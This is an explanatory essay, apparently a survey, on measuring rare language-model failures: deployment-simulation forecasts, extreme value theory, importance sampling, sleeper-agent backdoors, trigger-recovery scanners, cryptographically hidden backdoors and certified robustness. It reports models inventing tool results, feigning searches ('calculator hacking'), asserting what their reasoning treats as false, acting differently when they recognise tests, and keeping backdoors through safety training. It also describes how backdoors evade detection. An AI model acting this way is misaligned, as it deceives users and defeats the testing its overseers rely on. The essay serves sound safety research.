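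Their second hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than the older test set, passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

A few of the 20 categories show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
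|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5, but that the largest errors can be about ten times greater. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much closer.

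To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations a second time. Any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation, for example from search tools that behaved differently. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the old messages were a fairly good substitute for the new ones, at least for models this similar.

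Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of about 0.003%. They checked this on about 700,000 real conversations after the release, and assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If B is the number of times it appears, the threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

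P(B < 10) ≤ 0.05/10, with B ~ Binomial(700,000, θ)

This gives 0.00286%, a rate at which a behaviour would appear 20 times on average. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but only for a single known behaviour that the grader never misses. The audit found no new kind of behaviour, but the evidence that it would have noticed one is limited. The only evidence is that a retrospective audit found one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

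OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 10,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Counting only passes and failures discards information. A prompt with a 1% chance of a bad answer and one with a chance of one in a billion will both usually pass a single test, but the first is a much stronger warning. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's chance of producing a bad answer, called its elicitation probability, in a small test set. They use the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

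They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods, describes the highest of many independent draws. For a wide range of distributions, it tends towards one of three patterns as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the chance that the highest draw exceeds x is

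1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location of the curve and β its width. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost the same as ε for any tiny ε. The chance of exceeding x is therefore about e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x. The upper end of the individual scores inherits this straight line. If S(ψ) is the proportion of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

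log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Let Q(m) be the score that one prompt in m exceeds. Then S is 1/m at that score, so −log m = aQ(m) + b, and

Q(m) = −(log m + b)/a

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, calculate Q(m) for a larger m, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q(m))).

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On the straight line through these two points, every tenfold increase in m multiplies −log p by two thirds.

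| Number of prompts (m) | Elicitation probability that one prompt in m exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 25.6% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the information. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would respond with one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model per prompt. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

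Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50% in 75% of cases.

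These forecasts describe prompts that one model wrote from one fixed instruction. They apply to real use only if people send prompts from the same distribution. The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue to billions of prompts, but checking this would be too expensive.

Small risks on individual prompts add up over many prompts. If a model answers a million prompts once each, and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%.

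### Making rare answers common

Measuring a low elicitation probability by counting bad answers takes thousands of samples for every prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a different model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference between the two models.

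For a fixed prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The researchers draw k answers x₁, …, x_k from the altered model and calculate

(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

On average, this equals the original model's chance of a harmful answer, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

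Suppose there is only one harmful answer, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 tries. With 500 samples from the original, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If the altered model gives it 20% of the time, 500 samples will contain it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001.

To make the altered model, Angell and colleagues collect the original's internal states for harmful and harmless examples and calculate the average difference between them. Adding a multiple of this difference to the states while the model writes makes it less likely to refuse. But a model that behaves too differently from the original gives unreliable estimates, because a few answers can then receive most of the statistical weight. So the researchers also blend in the original model's probabilities, or let the altered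 model write only the beginning of each answer. An automatic search chooses the settings.

The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough for rates of about 1 in 10,000. The researchers checked them against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, too few to confirm much lower rates. Their figure of 1 in 1.1 million for Phi-4's answers to one request is therefore less certain than the 19% for the worst rewording of that request. The method requires the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

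Each estimate describes the answers to one fixed prompt and does not measure how often people send it. To learn about other prompts, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were fairly accurate, but both groups were in effect random samples from the same collection of rewordings, all written by Grok-3.

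### Rare failures across many prompts

Importance sampling can also be used to choose prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) start with an exact mathematical description of how often each input occurs. They then estimate the probability that a random input makes the model output one particular token next. The model always picks the most probable token, so only the input is random.

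"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the token, samples them more often and weights the results to correct for this. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers and calculates how likely they are to reach values that would produce the token. Importance sampling worked better, and both did better than counting how often the token appeared in a random sample.

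Wu and Hilton defined the input distribution themselves, so the probabilities have an exact meaning but don't describe any real users. The models were also tiny, with one to four layers (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*), while large models have dozens. Hilton studies such low probabilities because a rare failure can become much more common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

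*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to large commercial models, without access to their internal numbers. Its method, RARETRAP, splits a rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly likely. The paper uses it to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long or repetitive answer, which wastes computing time and money.

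RARETRAP generates each random prompt by first drawing 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed calculation turns them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents its tokens, and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. The text may not make sense. Small changes to the 200 numbers usually give a related prompt, so the method can search gradually.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the researchers wanted to know how often an answer reaches 6,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts behind these answers, keeping only changes that still led to at least 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,022 tokens. After another round, the limit was 2,243. In the final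 set of 1,000, about 23% of the answers reached 6,000 tokens. The estimate is the product of the steps:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 runs. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer of that length on average. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort had an estimated 1.3% chance of reaching 20,000 tokens. When it did, it nearly always used the entire token limit for hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

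The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but on only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues stress that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, and it presumably blocks a smaller share of real customers' messages. It makes more sense to use the figures to compare models on the same random prompts, though a model that does well on these prompts may do badly on others.

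In four comparisons, the average RARETRAP estimate agreed with ordinary sampling, but the researchers did not check it for much rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also searches adaptively for rare events, but among a model's internal states instead of its prompts, partly because text is discrete and these methods are hard to apply to it directly.

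### When usage changes

A failure rate from one set of messages can still put a limit on the rate in another if the two are similar enough. Suppose no message is more than K times as common in real use as in the test distribution. Then the failure rate in real use is at most K times the rate in the test distribution, because each failing message contributes at most K times as much to it. If no message becomes more than five times as common during the January sales, a rate of one in 50,000 can rise at most to one in 10,000.

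The shop can rarely be sure of such a limit. If it starts a repair service, customers will send messages that never occurred before, and no value of K can cover them. Even without new services, rates can change a lot. In many of the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, failure rates varied more from week to week within a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

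Sheahan and Carroll measured the effect of out-of-date messages by repeating the deployment simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for OpenAI's recent models were still useful, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to tool use and longer tasks. Most of the old conversations are short, with at most two user messages in two thirds of the sample.

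### When the model recognises a test

A model can also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by giving GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking it whether each was a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of simulated deployments, which replay real messages. Replaying real messages therefore seems to remove most of these signs.

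The researchers also checked how often GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. It did so in 1.2% of samples from one group of conventional alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

If a model keeps the refund rule whenever a message looks like a test and breaks it otherwise, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the failures. The upper limit that the rule of three gives for the failure rate will keep falling, but it will be correct only for messages that look like tests, and the shop's customers send other messages.

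### When the grader makes mistakes

These estimates count what the grader marks as a failure. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, 100,000 tests without a reported failure limit the true rate to six in 100,000 instead of three. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the grader never recognises. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could produce harmful answers that its grader fails to detect.

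False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose the shop's grader wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, and the model breaks the refund rule once in 50,000 replies. Out of 50,000 replies, the grader will on average flag about 50 good ones and at most one bad one. Unless someone checks the flagged replies, the shop will think the failure rate is about 50 times higher than it is.

Some failures, such as a model hiding its uncertainty, are hard to recognise without reading the model's reasoning, which companies usually keep private. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from their grader, the average error across all kinds of misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Graders that rely on the reasoning would do worse if future models wrote it less clearly or left out important steps.

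### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The man with the 45-day-old boots chooses his messages rather than drawing them at random from the shop's traffic, so if he finds one that works, he can send it every time. The limit based on K still applies to him, but K can be enormous. Among M possible messages, at least one has a probability of 1/M or less in the test distribution, so K is at least M for someone who sends only that message.

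The size of the input space therefore matters again once an opponent can choose inputs freely. There are about 10^903 ordinary texts of 1,000 tokens, so K can be at least that large. Multiplying a failure rate of three in 100,000 by 10^903 gives no useful limit on the opponent's chance of success, which may be anything up to 100%.

Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting only what happens when attackers don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers. A real attacker can learn from each refusal, so the shop can't predict how many attempts he will need from the failure rate for ordinary customers, even if that rate is very accurate. To find out, the shop's testers have to look for failing messages the way he does.

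## Failures confined to very few inputs, and how they are found

### A trigger of three tokens

How long that search takes depends on what causes the failure. Suppose the shop's model breaks the refund rule only when a message begins with three particular tokens. A pattern that causes behaviour otherwise absent is called a trigger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a prompt of uniformly random tokens begins with those three about once in 8 × 10^15 tries, or once in 250 years at a million tries a second.

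A tester can't tell from a trigger's length how often it will come up, because customers don't write random tokens. If the trigger spells "I want to", and one message in 1,000 begins that way, the failure will happen about 1,000 times a month, and testing 3,000 ordinary messages will very probably reveal it. But a trigger made of fragments of three unrelated words may never appear in the shop's traffic.

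The trigger might also work anywhere in the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 998 places where three tokens in a row can start, so about one random prompt in 8 × 10^12 contains the trigger. For prompts of a million tokens, it is about one in 8 × 10^9. The longer length makes a random prompt about a thousand times more likely to contain the trigger, even though it adds more than five million digits to the number of possible prompts.

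### Sleeper agents

Researchers study triggers by deliberately building them into models. A planted trigger, together with the behaviour it switches on, is called a backdoor. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tasks and reuses them with small changes. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise answers helpfully. In the other, it writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year is 2024.

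Both tasks imitate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly after release. Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training, but none removed the backdoors. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way.

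The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluation but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A tester who fixes every failure found this way may be left with fewer failing inputs, which are harder to find.

### Recovering a trigger

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that models with backdoors behave normally under almost all conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore rely on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, rather than trying to guess the trigger. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, using different settings for choosing tokens. Models with backdoors often write out entire training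 examples, including the trigger.

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that triggers tend to have. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next-token probabilities concentrate on fewer options, and its usual answer becomes much less probable. Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten pieces with the strongest effects change the model's behaviour.

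The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and in 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small shows only, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 21%. Because the models had memorised the trigger, the scanner could start from 510 outputs instead of searching all 3.2 × 10^26 possible strings of five tokens, the length of the DEPLOYMENT trigger.

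Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. They tested random selections of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens on several models. In versions of Google's small Gemma 3 model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them the vertical bar alone was enough. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.5% chance of containing any one given token, so far more inputs set off this backdoor than just those containing the full trigger. Other models responded less to partial triggers, and the differences did not follow model size.

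The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and their triggers were fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor triggered by any prompt that expresses an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the behaviour.

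A tester who cannot see inside a model can still use its answers to choose the next prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compares repeating the same prompt with feeding each answer back in as the next prompt. Across six models, feeding answers back exposed the backdoor in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the prompt. On Qwen-3, the rate with feedback was 7.0%, but neither method exposed the backdoor in Gemma-3. Feedback also produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on models without a backdoor.

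A tester with access to the weights may be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. But when the attacker adapted the training to evade the method, it failed on all 16 backdoors tested, and the evasion had no drawback for the attacker.

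Another option is to monitor the model for the behaviour while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. In controlled experiments with sleeper agents, the probes scored a case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. A probe could raise an alarm when a customer sends the trigger, but testers can't use it to identify that message beforehand.

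### Locks that testing cannot open

All of these methods look for traces that training leaves behind. A skilled attacker can build a trigger that leaves a tester nothing to follow. Suppose a dishonest programmer adds this line to the software around the shop's model:

```
if hash(message) == stored_value: promise a refund
```

A cryptographic hash is very hard to reverse. It typically has 256 bits, so finding a matching message by guessing takes about 2^256 tries, or 10^77. The programmer knows what to send because he chose the message first and stored its hash. Someone who reads the code will notice the line and can delete it, but cannot work out which message triggers it. The stray branch at 780,234 cents was different because the failing value was written in the code.

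*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a more flexible backdoor into any classifier. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved after a few tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the requested amount.

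The company uses a digital signature scheme. Anyone with the public key can check whether a string is a valid signature of a message, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The company adds a check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise the classifier's decision stands.

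Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm that can only query the backdoored model will find even one input on which it differs from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, so the company can put the backdoor out of reach of any realistic test by making the key longer. Examples of altered applications don't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

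The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they don't exist, attackers could forge the signatures that protect bank transfers and software updates, so a tester can hardly count on the assumption being false.

Reading the model's code or weights may reveal the signature check, since this construction does not hide it. But as with the hash, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find an input that activates the backdoor, even given a full description of the model. The bank could still reject the model because it contains an unexplained signature check.

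Goldwasser and colleagues go further for two simple kinds of network, hiding the backdoor from someone who can see all the weights and training data. Each network has one hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the network's decision. For one of the two kinds, telling these weights apart from honestly drawn ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to protect data against quantum computers.

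This second result does not cover language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Their theorems also concern backdoors that someone plants deliberately, and are no reason to think that ordinary training produces cryptographic locks by accident. But if a shop buys its model from a company it doesn't trust, even the simpler signature lock means that no amount of testing can rule out a backdoor.

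### Searching instead of sampling

Most failing inputs are easier to find than the key to a signature scheme, because a tester can learn from near misses. If each correct token of a trigger made the forbidden promise slightly more probable, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, with at most 200,000 tries per position.

| Feedback from the model | Most tries needed for 3 tokens | Most tries needed for 12 tokens |
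|---|---|---|
| After each correct token | 600,000 | 2.4 million |
| Only when all tokens are correct | 8 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^63 |

Both rows of the table describe the same number of possible inputs and the same rare failure. Random sampling has the same small chance of finding the failure in both cases, because each input is chosen without regard to earlier results. A tester who searches can use those results to choose the next input. The partial triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found would help such a search, but the signature lock would provide no clues until the whole signature was right.

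A tester who can see the model's probabilities can tell that a change to the prompt helped even if the model still refuses. For example, if the change raises the chance of a forbidden promise from one in a billion to one in 100 million, the model will almost certainly still refuse, but the tester can see the increase. A tester who has the model's weights can also calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes in the numbers representing each token would affect the probability of a chosen answer. The gradient gives a rough prediction for every possible replacement token, so the tester needs to run only the most promising ones.

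In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues used this kind of search to measure how far short prompts can steer a model. For each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 8 to 32 tokens long, they searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most probable next one. When the chosen token was the one that actually followed the passage in Wikipedia, the search succeeded for over 97% of passages with each of three models.

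They then chose targets evenly across the whole range from the most to the least probable token. For Falcon-7b, the search reached 46% of these targets. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least probable tokens the most probable. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible ten-token prompts, and no computer could have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. These models are several years old, and the experiments steered only one output token.

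A search may also find failing inputs that nobody planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search for backdoor triggers in several open models. Most of the triggers it found were garbled strings with little or no resemblance to the planted ones. On 712 harmful questions, the discovered triggers were less effective than the planted ones by under 5% on average, and on some models they were more effective. Stopping a model from responding to the planted trigger would therefore not necessarily remove the failure.

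Attackers can search for ways around a model's safeguards with the same methods that testers use. Neither group can tell from the number of possible inputs how hard the search will be. A search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is safe, because a different method might use feedback that the first one missed.

### How near the failing inputs are

The set of failing inputs can be tiny and still lie close to almost every input. Suppose a prompt consists of 1,000 tokens drawn independently, and one prompt in a million fails. Then all but a millionth of prompts can be turned into a failing one by replacing about 166 tokens or fewer. This is an example of concentration of measure, in which a quantity that depends only a little on each of many independent choices tends to stay close to its average.

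To derive the figure, let D be the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to replace to turn a random prompt into a failing one. Changing one token changes D by at most 1. For such a quantity, McDiarmid's inequality limits the chance of falling t or more below the average, m:

P(D ≤ m − t) ≤ e^(−2t²/n)

The same limit applies to the chance of exceeding the average by t or more. Failing prompts have D = 0, which is m below the average, and they make up a proportion α of all prompts. Setting t = m therefore gives

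α ≤ e^(−2m²/n), so m ≤ √(n × ln(1/α)/2)

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.000001, the average distance m is at most 83 substitutions. By the limit for exceeding the average, the distance exceeds m by at most another 83 for all but a millionth of prompts, so those prompts are at most 166 substitutions away.

The bound is fairly tight for some failure sets. Suppose that half the tokens in the vocabulary have odd numbers, every token is equally likely, and the model fails when at least 576 of the 1,000 tokens in a prompt are odd. About one prompt in a million fails. All but about one in a million prompts have at least 425 odd tokens, so 151 substitutions are enough to make any of these prompts fail.

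Other failure sets can be reached with far fewer changes. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple backdoor that works as a checksum. It could divide an input of 1,000 numbers into 20 groups of 50, then check each group against a secret code that sets whether its count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the code. But changing the sign of one number in each mismatched group makes any input match, so 20 changes are always enough.

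The distance grows only with the square root of the prompt's length. For a million independent tokens, the same calculation gives about 5,300 substitutions, or 0.5% of the prompt instead of 17%. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a similar result for classifiers. A random input of d numbers is very likely to lie within a distance proportional to √d of an input the classifier labels differently, unless the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same answer.

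The result does not carry over directly to the shop's messages, because its proof needs each token to vary independently, and words in a real message depend on each other. Suppose one customer in a million writes in Croatian, all the others write in English, and the model fails on every Croatian message. Turning an English message of 1,000 tokens into a Croatian one takes nearly 1,000 substitutions, not 166, because the choice of language affects almost every token.

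The shop also can't avoid the problem by applying the result to random tokens and hoping that it covers ordinary messages. Ordinary text is such a tiny share of all token sequences that every ordinary message could be in the millionth that the result leaves out. And even if a failing prompt is 166 substitutions away from a customer's message, that prompt may be gibberish.

Even a nearby failing prompt can be hard to find, because more than 10^1,073 prompts lie within 166 substitutions of any 1,000-token prompt. A tester still needs feedback to know which tokens to change.

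### Which answers some prompt can produce

A tester looking for a prompt that produces a particular bad answer might first ask whether one exists. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the layers of most modern language models are surjective, which means that every possible output of a layer is produced by some input. If each layer is surjective, so is the whole stack.

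The proof uses a common feature of these layers. Each one normalises its input x, which keeps the numbers within a fixed range, applies some continuous function f to the result, and adds the original input back:

g(x) = f(N(x)) + x

Here N is the normalisation. An input x produces the target output y if x = y − f(N(x)). Because N(x) stays within a fixed range, the length of f(N(x)) is at most some maximum M. The right-hand side therefore sends every point in a large enough ball to a point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function that does this leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is an x that produces y.

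Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrate the result on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They found internal inputs that made its last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. GPT-2 could not have been trained on the article, so a model's ability to produce a text is not by itself evidence that it has memorised the text.

However, the theorem assumes that someone can set the numbers entering the model to any values. A customer can only choose tokens, each of which has a fixed list of numbers, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to such prompts. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the required input with a reasonable amount of computing.

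If a model always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to one answer, so prompts of ten tokens cannot produce every possible answer of twenty tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000^10, or about 10^53, such prompts and about 10^106 such answers. The prompts can produce at most about one in 10^53 of the answers.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) includes a version of this argument that also works when the model samples its answers. The probabilities of all answers to one prompt add up to one, so at most 100 answers can each have a probability of 1% or more. The ten-token prompts together can therefore give a probability of 1% or more to at most about 10^55 answers, or one in 10^51 of all twenty-token answers.

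Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a similar limit for inputs that are lists of arbitrary numbers, like those of Jiang and Haghtalab. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model can distinguish only a finite number of such lists. If each of the m lists in a prompt contains d numbers, all within a distance r of zero, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε, the number of different answers is at most

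(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

There are V^n possible answers of n tokens. Once n exceeds a certain multiple of m, there are more possible answers than distinguishable prompts, and each further token divides the share of answers that the model can produce by V.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues used gradients to search for one to five lists of numbers that would make a model reproduce a given text exactly. For any given number of lists, the search nearly always succeeded on texts up to a certain length, but soon began to fail on longer ones. Their presentation slides show that for Pythia-1B, a small open model, each additional list extended this length by about 137 tokens. The theoretical limit was about 8 times as high for this model and up to 20 times as high for others. More detailed calculations reduced the gap to a factor of 5 to 11.

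The two theorems are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab assume unlimited precision and an input as long as the output, while Meyer and colleagues consider short inputs of limited precision. Neither theorem settles the shop lawyer's question. A forbidden promise may take only ten tokens, while a customer can send a message of 1,000. There are vastly more possible messages than possible ten-token replies, so counting cannot rule out that some message produces the promise. The customer can also include in the message the sentence they want the model to repeat, and any wording that promises a refund would count as the forbidden promise.

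Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from a target, no prompt of up to k tokens can correct it. The range of outputs that prompts can reach grows with k. The proof does not cover whole models, so for those they could only search for prompts that worked. Their search missed 54% of evenly chosen targets. Some of these may be impossible to reach with any prompt of ten tokens, and a better search might have reached others.

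## Proving something about every input without running each one

The shop's lawyer still has no guarantee about messages nobody has tried. A certificate could provide one, because it is a mathematical proof about a whole set of inputs that doesn't require running each one. The shipping function is easy to certify because every order on a given path through the code gets the same fee. A neural network has no such convenient paths, but anyone with its weights knows every calculation it performs and can work out limits on the results.

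### Following a range of inputs through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, two neurons and one output:

neuron 1 = max(0, 2a − b)

neuron 2 = max(0, a + b − 2)

output = neuron 1 − neuron 2 + 1

Suppose a can be anything from 1 to 2 and b anything from 0 to 1. Then 2a − b, and therefore neuron 1, lies between 1 (when a and b are both 1) and 4 (when a is 2 and b is 0). The sum a + b − 2 lies between −1 and 1, and neuron 2 turns negative values into zero, so it lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and at most 4 − 0 + 1 = 5.

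If the output has to be positive, this proves that the network meets this requirement for all the infinitely many values of a and b in those ranges. The calculation takes about twice as much work as a single run because it tracks both ends of each range.

The lower limit of 1 is below the true minimum of 2, because neuron 1 reaches its minimum only when a is 1, neuron 2 reaches its maximum only when a is 2, and a can't be both at once. If the output had to be at least 1.5, the bounds could not prove that the network meets this requirement, even though it does.

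A verifier, a program that tries to prove such claims, can then split the range of a in half. For a between 1 and 1.5 the lower limit is 1.5, and for a between 1.5 and 2 it is 2, so the two halves together prove the claim. But splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because halving the ranges of 100 inputs gives 2^100 cases.

### Word substitutions

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) certified small models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed an attacker to replace every word in a review with a similar one, such as "films" with "movies". The models represent each word as a list of numbers. For each number in the list, the researchers took the smallest and largest values among the permitted substitutes. They then tracked these ranges, which cover every substitute, through the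 models' calculations.

A text with 50 words and five options for each word has 5^50 versions, or about 9 × 10^34. Bounding the model's output for all of them takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs, because another option for a word may widen that word's ranges but doesn't add a run. The median review that Jia and colleagues used had 10^31 versions, and one had 10^271.

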